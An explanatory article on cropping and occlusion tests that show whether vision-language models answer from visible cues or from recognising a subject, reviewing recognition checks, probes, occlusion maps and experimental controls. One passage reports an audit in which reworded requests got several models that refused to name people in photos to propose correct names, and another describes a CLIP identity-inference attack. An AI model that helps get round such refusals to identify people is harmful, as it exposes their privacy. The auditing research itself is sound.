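# How cropping and occlusion test whether vision-language models rely on visible cues or recognised identity

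## Visible cues and recognised identity

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. When it correctly answers a question about a picture, it may have used what the picture shows, or it may have recognised the subject and filled in the rest from its training. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the answer alone, so they alter the picture and ask the question again. They either crop it, keeping a rectangular part and discarding the rest, or occlude it, covering a chosen region and leaving the rest in place. If a model still gives a man's profession when only his face is left, it cannot have got that answer from his clothes.

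### How an image reaches the language model

Most vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model, the kind of network behind text chatbots. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) describes the common layout as an encoder *g*, a projection *W* and a language model *f*. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and turns them into lists of numbers. The projection converts those lists into visual tokens, which are in the format that the language model uses for text. (A token is the unit that a language model processes; in text it is a word or a piece of one.) The visual tokens and the tokens of the question form one sequence, from which the language model computes its answer, *f*([*W*·*g*(image), question]).

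The encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Averaging over neighbouring patches then leaves 256 visual tokens. Each token corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a small face in a group photograph may get only one. However, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the usual type of encoder, a transformer, passes information between patches. Each finished token therefore reflects both local detail and the structure of the whole image, so a token for a sleeve can also contain information about the room.

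Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models, most of which use patches of 16 pixels and cap visual tokens at one of five values between 70 and 1,120. The 12-billion-parameter model has no encoder and instead uses a single matrix multiplication to feed squares of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) locates the encoder's work in the early and middle layers of that language model, which suggests that the work moves there rather than disappearing.

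A vision-language model's stored knowledge can affect its answer because the network that holds this knowledge also processes the visual tokens. A language model learns many facts from text, and further training on images links some of them to appearances. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind the Qwen3-VL models, built part of its training data around well-defined entities, such as animals, landmarks, food and vehicles, and sampled the prominent ones more heavily. The captions in that data identify the main entity and describe its appearance and surroundings. A model trained on them learns to name a subject and to describe it from the same picture, and the captions don't separate the two skills.

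In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) examined how five vision-language models use stored facts to answer questions. In the underlying language models, early layers retrieve facts about a subject at the positions of its name. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B use a similar pathway when the subject appears in an image, but three LLaVA-family models form a usable representation of the subject only after the layers that would have retrieved the facts. When Venhoff and colleagues copied the missing early-layer outputs from the language models into the LLaVA models, they recovered an average of 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they copied them into random positions. Vision-language models can therefore use knowledge from text to answer questions about images, but how well they do so depends on the model.

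### Cues, identity and recall

A *visible cue* is a feature in the pixels that the model receives, such as a face, a uniform, a written word or a background. The *recognised identity* is the particular person, work, place or event that the model identifies in the image, correctly or not. *Recall* means producing facts about the subject that the model stored during training and that the image does not show. If a model describes a photograph of a woman in a red coat and adds that she was born in Lyon, the coat is a visible cue, while her birthplace is recalled unless a caption states it.

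The psychologists Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young proposed a similar sequence for human face recognition in 1986. In their model, which *Independent measurement of face perception, face matching, and face memory* summarises, a face first activates the stored representation of a known face, then facts such as the person's occupation, and only then the name. Young (2018) makes the practical point in *Faces, people and the brain* that recognising someone gives access to whatever one has stored about them.

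Vision-language models do not obviously follow the same order. Cohen and colleagues had each model name the subjects of pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, then asked it factual questions about those it had named correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 925 subjects correctly, but its average accuracy on the questions was 27.6% when they referred to the image and 45.3% when they gave the name. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2-VL, at 43.3% against 47.6%. A common mistake on questions about the subject's spouse or parent was to give the subject's own name, as if the model had stopped after identifying the subject. A model can therefore recognise a subject and still fail to recall the fact the question asks for.

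Newer models more often fail at an earlier step, identifying what the picture shows. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. By another AI model's classification, an average of 76.3% of the wrong answers followed a misidentification. When a name replaced the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

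Recognition also depends on visible cues, so it is not the opposite of looking at the picture. One example from Min and colleagues is a painting of two bearded men in reddish robes. Reasoning that described the men in general terms led to the wrong title, *The Two Doctors*, while reasoning that picked out two keys, the traditional attribute of Saint Peter, led to the right answer. To test this pattern on many images, they took reasoning that had led to a wrong identity, cut it just before the first wrong guess, inserted some text and let the model continue. Inserting a distinctive visual detail raised the rate of correct identifications by 13.3 percentage points over inserting nothing, while an additional general description raised it by 2.1. When the text was inserted after the wrong guess, the detail added 7.2 points and the description did not help. They used only details that let another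 model name the subject from the wording alone, without the image. The experiment measures how much a distinctive cue helps once it is stated in the model's reasoning, not how often models find such cues unaided.

Any answer that depends even partly on the image starts from visible cues. The model may answer directly from those cues, or it may first use them to recognise an identity and then answer from that identity.

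### Three routes to a statement

On the *direct route*, the model bases its statement on a visible cue without using an identity. For example, it reports a red coat because the picture shows one. On the *identity route*, the model uses cues to recognise an identity, then bases its statement on stored facts about that identity. On the *wording route*, the model gets the answer from the question alone.

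The direct route and the identity route are hard to separate. Cohen and colleagues wanted questions that a model could answer only by recognising the subject, so they removed those about visible traits such as eye colour. They concede that some of the remaining questions can still be answered without recognition. For example, a model can guess an athlete's native language from his national team shirt without recognising him.

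Reliance on the question's wording is easier to test, because researchers can remove the image. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) replaced each image with a white canvas and discarded every question that any of their four models still answered correctly. They also dropped yes-or-no and either-or questions. Together, the two filters cut 6,300 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings to 4,863, and 4,400 questions about plants and animals to 2,116. A milder version of the problem occurs with diagrams. *Chimera* (2025) describes a "knowledge-recall shortcut", in which models answer from background knowledge instead of using the drawing.

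### Individuals, images, roles and kinds

"The model recognised it" is ambiguous. The model may have recognised an individual, a particular image, a role or a kind of object, and there are no sharp boundaries between these.

A model may recognise a particular image without being able to recognise the person in it. If one photograph of a person appeared many times in its training data, the model may identify them in that photograph but fail on a new one. This risk is greatest with famous photographs. The painting of the two men is a harder case because "Saints Peter and Paul" both names the men and works as a title. A model could give that answer by recognising this painting, or by inferring who the men are from the keys and the book, as it could with any similar painting.

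Cohen and colleagues noticed that models did better on some subjects with the picture than with the name. Their example is a footballer in a French national shirt, which implies that he speaks French. A model could infer this from his role as a team member, without recognising him as an individual. But a model that recognised his face could recall the same fact and give the same answer.

A supporter wearing the same shirt can be mistaken for a player. Recognising a team shirt identifies a kind of garment, which suggests the wearer's role but does not prove it. Cohen and colleagues list this mistake among the factors that could have affected their results.

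Min and colleagues give an example, an aerial photograph of a university campus, that shows the difference between recognising a kind of building and recognising a particular one. Identifying the most conspicuous building as a large white domed stadium leads to the answer University of Northern Iowa, while identifying it as the Carrier Dome leads to Syracuse University.

A model can recall facts about a kind of thing without recognising a particular individual. Vo and colleagues show a model a pale tussock moth and ask where the insect is native to. The answer, Asia and Europe, has to come from stored facts about the species. The model in their example confirmed the species but said it was native to the East Coast of North America. Knowing about a kind and recognising it in a picture are also separate abilities. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared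 the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 on cultural concepts. The larger version scored about 29 points higher at describing a concept in text, but only 11 points higher at recognising it in an image.

### A chef in a kitchen

In an invented example, a photograph shows a well-known chef in a white jacket in a restaurant kitchen. Asked "What is this person's job in the restaurant?", the model answers "a chef". A researcher then makes three altered versions: the face alone, the jacket with the face covered and the kitchen cropped away, and the kitchen without the man. The pattern of answers across these versions should differ depending on whether the model relies on visible cues or recognised identity.

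| Version | Direct route | Identity route | Wording route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | "A chef", from the jacket or the kitchen | "A chef", recalled once the model has recognised the man | "A chef", a likely guess for a restaurant |
| Face alone | No basis for an answer | "A chef", if the face is enough for recognition | "A chef" |
| Jacket, face covered | "A chef", from the jacket | No basis, unless something like an embroidered name gives him away | "A chef" |
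| Kitchen alone | "A chef", if the kitchen works as a cue without the jacket | No basis, unless the kitchen is recognisably his | "A chef" |

The full photograph doesn't help distinguish the routes, because they all produce the same two-word answer. The face alone is the most useful version for telling the direct route from the identity route. However, a model that relies on the question's wording also gives the same answer to that version, so the researcher has to ask the question with a blank image as well.

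Even with no basis for naming a man's profession, a model may guess it from his face. Young points out that people infer age, gender, mood and even personality from faces, and a model could pick up similar associations with jobs. A model that fails when shown only the face may still have recognised the man but failed to recall his profession, as LLaVA-1.5-7B often did with its 925 subjects. Researchers therefore need to measure recognition separately.

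### Why the route matters

When the chef is pictured in his kitchen, memory and the picture support the same answer, so it doesn't matter to the user which one the model relied on. Suppose instead that he poses in a judge's robe for a charity play (still an invented case). If asked his profession, a model on the identity route correctly answers "a chef", while one on the direct route wrongly answers "a judge". If asked what he is wearing, however, a model that relies on memory may report a white jacket that isn't in the picture. Memory can therefore help with some questions, but it is a poor guide to what the picture shows when the two differ.

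*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reviews work in which models answered from associations in language despite contrary evidence in the image. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes one mechanism by which a model that has a label for what it is shown can answer a visual comparison question from the label, without comparing the visual details. Models can also be misled without recognising an individual. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models often still confirmed that something was present after researchers had removed it from the image, apparently because the surrounding scene suggested it.

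Ordinary accuracy scores may not distinguish a model that remembers the subjects from one that examines the picture, because both may do equally well when a test consists of well-known subjects in their usual clothes and settings.

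## How to tell whether a model has recognised the subject

Cropping the chef's photograph down to his face removes the jacket and the kitchen, but it may also stop the model from recognising him. If the model then fails to give his job, a researcher who assumes that it still recognised him will wrongly conclude that its earlier answer came from the jacket. A researcher can also wrongly assume that covering his face prevents recognition, when the model may still recognise him from his build, his hair or the kitchen. A crop test therefore needs a *recognition check* on every version of the image, which is a separate question or measurement that shows whether the model recognised the subject.

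Experiments with CLIP show that recognition can depend heavily on the crop, so checking a model on a loose crop may reveal little about whether it recognises the person in a tight one. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text rather than writing answers, and many vision-language models use its image encoder. Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, measured how often CLIP models could pick out the names of people in photographs. From loose crops with a small area around the head, one large model yielded names for 44.8% of the people, at a setting where 95% of the names were correct. Tight crops of the face reduced this to 25.9%. For a second model, whose developers had blurred the faces in its training images, the figure fell from 36.3% to 2.1%.

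Recognition also varies between photographs of the same person. In a small test in *VLMs Need Words*, InternVL3.5-14B named Barack Obama in all four photographs of him. It named Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four, called him Paul Walker in another, and answered that it could not identify him in the other two.

### Asking for a name

The simplest check is to ask the model who or what the image shows, as Cohen and colleagues did before asking their factual questions. A model is unlikely to answer correctly by luck, because it has to produce the name itself.

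A model can give the correct name without recognising the subject if the name is written in the picture. Cohen and colleagues note that brand logos often contain the brand's name, so a model may name a logo without knowing its design. For *The Phantom Menace* (2024), Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues ran text-detection software over 25,000 pictures of 500 celebrities and removed 1,171 that showed part of the subject's name. The same precaution matters in crop tests because a crop can remove a caption along with the feature being tested.

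Open answers are also hard to mark because a model may give an alias, half a name, a broader category or a description, and someone has to decide which of these count. For this reason, Vo and colleagues gave up on open naming as their recognition check.

### Yes-or-no questions with distractors

Vo and colleagues asked four yes-or-no questions about each image, such as "Is the plant in the image [plant name]?" One question used the true name, and the other three used *distractors*, which are wrong names drawn at random from the same group (other mammals for a mammal, for example). The model passed only if it answered yes to the true name and no to all three distractors.

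The distractors guard against response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the image shows. A model that always answers yes fails on the distractors, and one that always answers no fails on the true name. If a model ignored the image and answered yes to each question independently with probability *p*, it would pass with probability *p*(1 − *p*)³, which is 6.25% when *p* is one half and at most about 10.5%.

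However, a model can pass this check without recognising the individual. Suppose a researcher covers the chef's face, asks whether the man is the chef, and then asks whether he is a particular footballer, senator or singer. A model that associates these people with their occupations can get all four answers right from the chef's jacket. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model had recognised him, even though the face was covered to prevent this. Other chefs of similar age and appearance would make better distractors, because the jacket would not rule them out.

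### Choosing among many names

A model is less likely to pick the right name by chance from a longer list. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, used a long list in their Identity Inference Attack, which tests whether CLIP's training data included pictures of a given person. They took up to 30 photographs of the person, 1,000 candidate names and 21 sentence templates, such as "a photo of" followed by a name. For each template, CLIP scored every photograph against every name, and the prediction was the name that scored highest on the most photographs. If the prediction was correct for even one template, they concluded that the person was in the training data.

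They first attacked models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Of the people they tested, 144 were in the collection, each appearing fewer than 300 times, and the attack detected more than 69% of them. It produced no false alarms, but only eight of the people tested were absent from the collection. For a more controlled experiment, they trained their own models on a set of 2.8 million images, to which they had added pictures of 100 people but not of another 100. When they added 75 pictures of each person, the attack detected over 95% of the people added, with false alarms below 1.8%. When they added only one picture of each, it still detected 24.9% of them in one of the models.

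Pooling 30 photographs shows whether CLIP links a name to a face in general. A crop test has to establish whether a model recognises the subject in one version of one image, which provides much less evidence. With several hundred photographs of each person, Webster and Furon's most successful attack named 32.5% of the people at a setting where 99.5% of the names were correct, but with ten photographs it named only 18.7%.

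Webster and Furon also raised the number of candidate names to about a million, taken from Wikipedia's pages on living people. They suspected that shorter lists let a model find the right name from race or gender alone, when few other candidates fit the person's appearance. Candidates who shared a first or last name with the right person caused further errors, so they accepted the top name only if it scored sufficiently higher than the second.

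A list of a million names is practical for CLIP, which scores them one at a time, but not for a model that has to read its options in a prompt. Webster and Furon therefore asked each vision-language model to propose about ten names, then had CLIP choose among those names and 10,000 distractors. Without the distractors, CLIP accepted too many invented names.

### Refusals and self-reports

A researcher can also ask the model whether it recognises the subject, without asking for a name. This *self-report* avoids the problem of aliases, but the researcher has no correct answer to compare it with. The model may answer yes without recognising the subject, or answer no because of how its developers trained it to respond to pictures of people. Asking who the subject is can help check a yes, but it can't show whether a no is true.

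Some developers train their models not to name people. Webster and Furon quote a 2024 usage policy from Anthropic, according to which the company's Claude models never identify people in images or imply that they recognise anyone. Refusal rates differ a good deal between models. In *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark of privacy-related questions about individuals, Phi-3.5-vision refused 35.5% of the English questions in the identity category, while Llama-4-Maverick refused none.

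A model that refuses to name a person may still have recognised them. In Webster and Furon's audit, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Pixtral-12B, all released in 2024, refused direct requests to name people in pictures. When Webster and Furon reworded the request, GPT-4o's proposals included the right name for 52.5% of 4,000 people, from one photograph of each, compared with 33.5% for Gemini-1.5-Pro and 8.4% for Pixtral-12B. The models proposed about ten names per person, so some of the correct names may have been guesses. But after CLIP filtered the proposals so that 95% of the remaining names were correct, GPT-4o still had the right name for 22.3% of the people.

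A refusal can be partial. In an example from *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), a model declined to identify a person in costume but offered to discuss the character and the setting, and speculated about which fictional character it was.

Even a model that does not refuse may leave out a name because the question did not call for one. Caldarella and colleagues gave five open models the same pictures with different requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the celebrity's name for 0.12% of the images when asked to describe the picture, 4.1% when asked who the person was, and 9.6% when asked who the *celebrity* was (each figure is an average over six phrasings). The model must therefore have been able to name many people whom it had only described. The word "celebrity" is a hint, and it may also encourage wrong guesses, which these figures don't count.

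A model may recognise a person but refuse to name them, so a missing name is poor evidence that it did not recognise the subject. Refusals can also distort the comparison between versions of an image in a crop test, because a model may refuse when the face is visible and answer when it is covered. Recording refusals, wrong names and "I don't know" separately shows when this happens. Landmarks and paintings mostly avoid the problem, since rules against naming people do not apply to them.

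### The attribution tree

Vo and colleagues used their yes-or-no check as the first step of a longer procedure called an *attribution tree*, which sorts a model's answers by where they went wrong. They applied it to Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using only the questions kept by their white-canvas filter.

If the model fails the recognition check, Vo and colleagues label the outcome "unknown entity". If it passes, they ask it the factual question about the image, and a correct answer counts as a success. If the answer is wrong, they repeat the question with the subject's name in it, so "What year was this actor born?" becomes "What year was Tom Cruise born?". They keep the image, but the model no longer needs it to identify the subject. They call the outcome an "unrecallable fact" if the model now answers correctly, and an "unknown fact" if it fails again.

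| Outcome | Recognition check | Question about the image | Question with the name | Share, celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Share, plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | Fails | – | – | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Success | Passes | Right | – | At most 34.9% | At most 20.8% |
| Unrecallable fact | Passes | Wrong | Right | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Unknown fact | Passes | Wrong | Wrong | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

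Most wrong answers came after the model had passed the recognition check, so a wrong answer to a factual question is weak evidence that the model failed to recognise the subject. The low success rates partly reflect the white-canvas filter, which removes questions that models can answer from the wording alone. The filter cannot show whether the remaining questions require the subject's identity or only a visible detail, such as a jacket.

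The tree has a fifth outcome, "visual-evidence failure", for degraded images in which the model no longer recognises a subject that it recognised in the original. Vo and colleagues degraded the images in four steps, each of which combined blur, random noise, JPEG compression and downsampling (shrinking the image and enlarging it again). From the mildest step to the harshest, the blur's width parameter rose from 2.5 to 5.5, the noise more than doubled in strength, the JPEG quality setting fell from 60 to 25, and the shrunken image went from 75% to 40% of its original size. They kept the first version of each image in which the model no longer recognised the subject, and left out images that it still recognised at the last step. The shares in the table exclude this outcome because its frequency depends on how many images the researchers choose to degrade.

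Vo and colleagues repeated only the question with the true name on the degraded images, without the distractors. A model that tends to answer no when an image is blurry would therefore seem to have stopped recognising the subject, while one that tends to answer yes would seem to still recognise it. A crop test that borrows this method should include all four questions at every step. Vo and colleagues caution that their degraded images do not represent cropping or occlusion. Blur weakens every cue at once, whereas a crop removes some cues and leaves others untouched.

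### Recognition without recall

The "unrecallable fact" outcome builds on work by Cohen and colleagues, who compared how well models answer questions about a subject when it is pictured and when it is named. Their dataset, PopVQA, contains 15,395 pictures of popular subjects, nearly two thirds of them celebrities. LLaVA-1.5-7B did worse with pictures than with names, even for subjects it had named correctly. The larger LLaVA-1.6-34B did better on both kinds of question, but a gap remained, with scores of 53.4% for pictures and 65.6% for names.

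Averages can hide this problem. Qwen2-VL's overall gap between accuracy with text and accuracy with images was small, but for celebrities it was 12.5 points. For paintings the gap was reversed, and the model was 44.5% accurate when it saw the painting and 27.6% accurate when it got the title. Cohen and colleagues suggest that seeing the painting allowed better-informed guesses. A small gap therefore does not prove that recall works well, because a picture can supply visible cues that make up for stored facts it makes harder to recall.

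In a crop test, passing the recognition check does not show that the model can use the subject's identity to answer the question. Suppose a model names the chef from his face alone but cannot give his job. It may not know his job, in which case it could not have used his identity to answer from any version of the photograph. Or it may know the job but fail to recall it from a picture. Asking "What is [name]'s job?" distinguishes these cases. If the model answers correctly but still cannot give the job from the face alone, it may still have recalled the job from his identity in the full photograph, where other cues may have helped.

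### Looking inside the model

With an open model, researchers can look for signs of recognition before the model answers. They record its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token, and train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict from them whether the model will pass a recognition check. Once trained, the probe doesn't need the model to name anyone. However, its training labels come from an ordinary recognition check, so it can reproduce that check's errors.

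Vo and colleagues trained such probes for each branch of their tree and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect and random guessing scores roughly the share of positive cases. Probes on states at the last image token averaged 86.7 at predicting recognition, a moderate improvement over the 74.5 for guessing. A measure based on the model's confidence in its answer scored 77.2. A probe trained on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings scored 74.7 on plants and animals. The scores for the two sets are not directly comparable because the share of recognised subjects differs, but the drop is a reason to test a probe on cropped images before trusting its results on them.

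A probe on the same states did far better at distinguishing subjects the model had never recognised from those it no longer recognised once the image was degraded, scoring 97.0 against 31.4 for guessing. But it could have done this by detecting blur rather than anything about recognition, because the first group's images were clean and the second's were blurred and noisy. In a crop test, a probe might similarly learn to detect black bars or missing backgrounds.

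Predicting what happened after recognition was harder. The best probe for separating facts the model had learned but could not recall from facts it had not learned scored 53.5, barely above the 49.8 for guessing. Vo and colleagues still used the predictions to choose a remedy for each question, with GPT-5 repairing the image, identifying the subject, rewriting the question or supplying facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Much of that gain came from facts that GPT-5 supplied, so it is stronger evidence that the help was useful than that the predictions were accurate.

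Information in the hidden states may also have no effect on the answer. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models sometimes internally associated pictures of an occupation such as babysitting with women but gave a male answer. The study concerns gender, but a model's hidden states could similarly contain information about a subject's identity that doesn't affect its answer.

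Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the hidden states and observing the answer. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on pictures of two different subjects and copied the states of the visual tokens from one run into the other at a chosen layer. In a test with subjects of different types, copying the states at any layer up to the 14th made the model name the subject of the picture they came from every time. When the states were copied at about layer 20 or later, the model mostly named the original subject, because the information had already moved to the tokens of the question and answer. This shows that the visual tokens carry an identity that the model uses when asked for a name. Testing whether it also uses that identity to answer a question about the subject's job would need a separate experiment.

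### Where to cut

Recognition may end abruptly as a crop shrinks. In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, Shimon Ullman and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of photographs in which people could still recognise a familiar kind of object, such as a horse or a ship. They called these pieces *minimal recognisable images* and found that cropping them slightly further could make most people fail to recognise the object.

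A model may stop recognising a subject at a different crop size from a person, and recognising a particular chef is a different task from recognising a horse, so researchers cannot judge by eye whether a crop still identifies the subject to a model. They can instead shrink the crop in small steps and repeat the recognition check at each one. If the model recognises the subject in one crop but not in the next, that pair is especially useful because the two images share nearly all their visible cues. If the model's answer about the chef's job also changes between those two crops, this would suggest that the answer depended on recognising him, provided that the removed strip did not contain a visible cue to his job, such as the collar of his jacket.

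## What cropping and occlusion change in the image

Trimming a narrow strip from a crop leaves the rest of the image almost unchanged. Most tests make larger edits, such as covering a chef's whole jacket or cropping the photograph to his face, and these change more than the cue under test. Covering the jacket puts a large flat patch in the middle of the photograph, while cropping to the face usually makes it much larger in the model's input. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be one of these side effects rather than the missing cue.

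### Editing the photograph

The researcher first decides which parts of the picture hold the cue, including any outside the object itself. A steel worktop may reflect a chef's jacket, and covering a person may leave their shadow in view. According to *Can Shadows Reveal Biometric Information?* (2022), shadows can reveal biometric information, most of it in the penumbra, the soft edge of the shadow.

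The next step is segmentation, or marking the exact pixels to keep or remove. A hand-drawn rectangle is enough for many crops. For irregular shapes, researchers can use a segmentation model such as SAM 3, which finds an object from a noun phrase like "the microwave". Someone should inspect the masks because these models make mistakes, and even a strip of white sleeve left outside the mask may reveal the jacket.

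The researcher then crops the image or fills the chosen region, usually with a single colour. The edited image has to match the model's input size, and the model's own software often resizes it automatically. Finally, the researcher asks the same question in the same words.

Some tests have to change the prompt along with the image. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) gave models a front view of a vehicle and asked them to find the same vehicle in a later picture from a rear-facing camera. The front view was a full scene, a crop or a plain silhouette, and the prompt specified which. The silhouette prompt, for example, included an instruction never to infer colour or texture. The wording may therefore account for part of any difference in results between the three versions.

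### Occlusion maps

Researchers began covering parts of images to study classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list instead of writing text. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier located the object in a picture or just used the surrounding context. They covered different parts of the image with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that moving the square across the image in fixed steps produces a heat map of the areas that most affect the output. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixels.

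An occlusion map records, for each position of the square, the classifier's original score for a label minus its score with the square in place. A positive difference means the covered area was evidence for the label, and a negative one suggests it was evidence for something else. The map also depends on the size of the square, because a small square may never cover a whole cue and a large one may cover several at once. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a picture of a cat and chose 35 pixels as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

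Fong and Vedaldi (2017) explained a classifier's output by perturbing the image and observing what changed. Researchers test vision-language models in the same way, but they usually cover a whole object or person because they want to test a cue they can name. Because these models write text, researchers often have to compare answers instead of subtracting scores.

### A filled region is still an input

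Filling a region with grey adds a grey shape to the image, and the model may respond to that shape instead of treating the region as missing. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) uses the term *missingness bias* for errors that models make based on the "missing" regions instead of the remaining pixels. Images with greyed-out regions are also unlike most of the model's training images.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which researchers removed parts of a photograph of a flatworm. Whichever parts were missing, ResNet-50, a convolutional network (an older design than the transformer), gave labels such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". A small vision transformer gave either its original label or one that fit what was left. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that covering random 16-by-16-pixel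 squares lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than covering the most important regions first. Scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, whereas the important regions tend to form a single patch.

Vision-language models can respond badly to a grey fill. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models to estimate the sizes of everyday objects, once with no image and once with a uniform grey one. Neither version shows the object, so the scores should be similar. Of the ten models that answered both ways, eight did worse with the grey image. Qwen3.5-397B got 24.8% of the answers right without an image but only 4.8% with a grey one. LLaVA-v1.6 answered normally without an image but gave a usable number for just one of 331 questions with the grey image.

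This complicates the white-canvas filter that Vo and colleagues used to discard questions that models could answer from the wording alone. A model that fails with a blank canvas might still have succeeded with no image, so some of those questions may have passed the filter. It is safer to test with both a blank canvas and no image, although some models require an image, including Molmo-7B-D, which returned nothing without one.

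### What the outline gives away

If a researcher covers a chef's hat with a grey patch that follows its edge exactly, the picture still shows the shape of a chef's hat. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes this leak using mutual information, *I*(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let *C* be the correct label, *M* the mask and *x′* the altered image. Then

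*I*(*C*; *x′*) = *I*(*C*; *x′* | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x′*).

The left-hand side is all the information about the label in the altered image. The first term on the right is the information the image adds once the mask is known, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The second term is the information in the mask's shape alone. The third term, which is subtracted, is any information in the mask that can't be recovered from the altered image. A flat grey fill usually leaves the mask plainly visible, so the third term is close to zero and the left-hand side includes nearly all the information from the mask's shape.

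A vehicle's outline alone can help a model identify it. Given Mots'oehli and Babeli's silhouettes, which have no colour, texture, lights or markings, GPT-5.5 picked the right vehicle 36.8% of the time without its reasoning mode and 43.8% with it. Random guessing was right 17.8% of the time.

Covering the hat with a rectangle, or with a mask that extends well past its edge, hides the hat's outline but also more of the surroundings, which may contain other cues.

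### Size, detail and position

Cropping avoids the grey patch but changes the scale. In Gemma 3, a face 112 pixels wide gets about four of the 256 visual tokens in the full photograph, but all 256 if a crop enlarges it to fill the frame. A crop from the original file may also give the model more detail, because shrinking a photograph from 3,584 pixels wide to the model's 896 loses fine detail. The model may then recognise a face that it could not recognise in the full photograph, even though the crop shows less of the scene.

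Mots'oehli and Babeli compared full scenes with crops on 500 pairs of pictures. Five of the six models they ran without reasoning did better with the crop, by 6.6 to 16.4 percentage points. The sixth always picked the first candidate. Human participants scored 94.0% with full scenes and 92.2% with crops. Cropping enlarged the vehicle as well as removing the surrounding scene, so the models' improvement doesn't show that the scene had distracted them. Mots'oehli and Babeli therefore attribute the differences to how they presented the input rather than to any single cue.

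In *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model received a crop alongside the full image, so no visual information was removed. On V\*-Bench, a test of small details in high-resolution pictures, adding a crop to every image raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 75.9% to 85.9%. That gain must have come from the crop's extra detail or from the attention it drew to one region. A crop that replaces the full image can have the same effects, which may hide the loss of a useful cue.

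Instead of cropping, researchers can keep the face at its original size and position and fill everything else with grey, but this brings back the problems of a filled region. Comparing the crop with the filled version can show whether a result depends on the type of edit.

### Controls in a test of object size

Meivar and colleagues built several such controls into one experiment. They tested size estimation because a single photograph does not determine an object's size. To estimate a microwave's height, a model has to rely on imperfect cues, such as the usual size of microwaves, the appearance of the one pictured, the objects beside it and the perspective. Removing one cue is therefore more likely to change the answer than in a task where another cue would be enough.

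The first set has 331 questions about the sizes of objects in 70 photographed scenes from kitchens, living rooms, offices and outdoors. The objects were measured with a tape, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true size. The two best models got about 31% right from the full photographs. A person got 39.3%, and ChatGPT 5.5 got 36.9% from the questions alone, so a model may estimate sizes correctly with little use of the picture. On a second set of 10,482 questions about nine common kinds of object, however, the same two models scored 38.9% and 43.6%, ahead of ChatGPT's 32.4%.

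For the main tests, Meivar and colleagues used SAM 3 to outline the objects and filled everything outside the chosen region with grey. One version kept only the object the question asked about, and another also kept a 50-pixel ring around it. A third kept a different object from the same photograph, with the question unchanged. The last kept a random rectangle with the same area as the original object. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 12 models.

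| Model | No image | Grey canvas | Full photograph | Object only | Object and ring | Wrong object | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.8 | 10.3 | 30.7 | 33.0 | 31.6 | 11.1 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.8 | 4.8 | 30.4 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 9.6 | 13.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 19.0 | 15.8 | 19.6 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.7 | 5.2 | 21.1 | 14.2 | 18.1 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
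| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10.9 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 17.3 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

Showing the wrong object instead of the right one reduced accuracy in eight of the 12 models by more than sampling error would explain. The largest drop was 20.3 points, for Qwen3-VL-235B. Meivar and colleagues calculated this drop from the questions that the model answered in both versions, so it differs slightly from the gap in the table. They conclude that "target identity", meaning which object is visible, such as a microwave or a kettle, is the visual cue that models use most reliably. Their photographs contain no identifiable people, and the experiment doesn't test whether a model recognises an individual.

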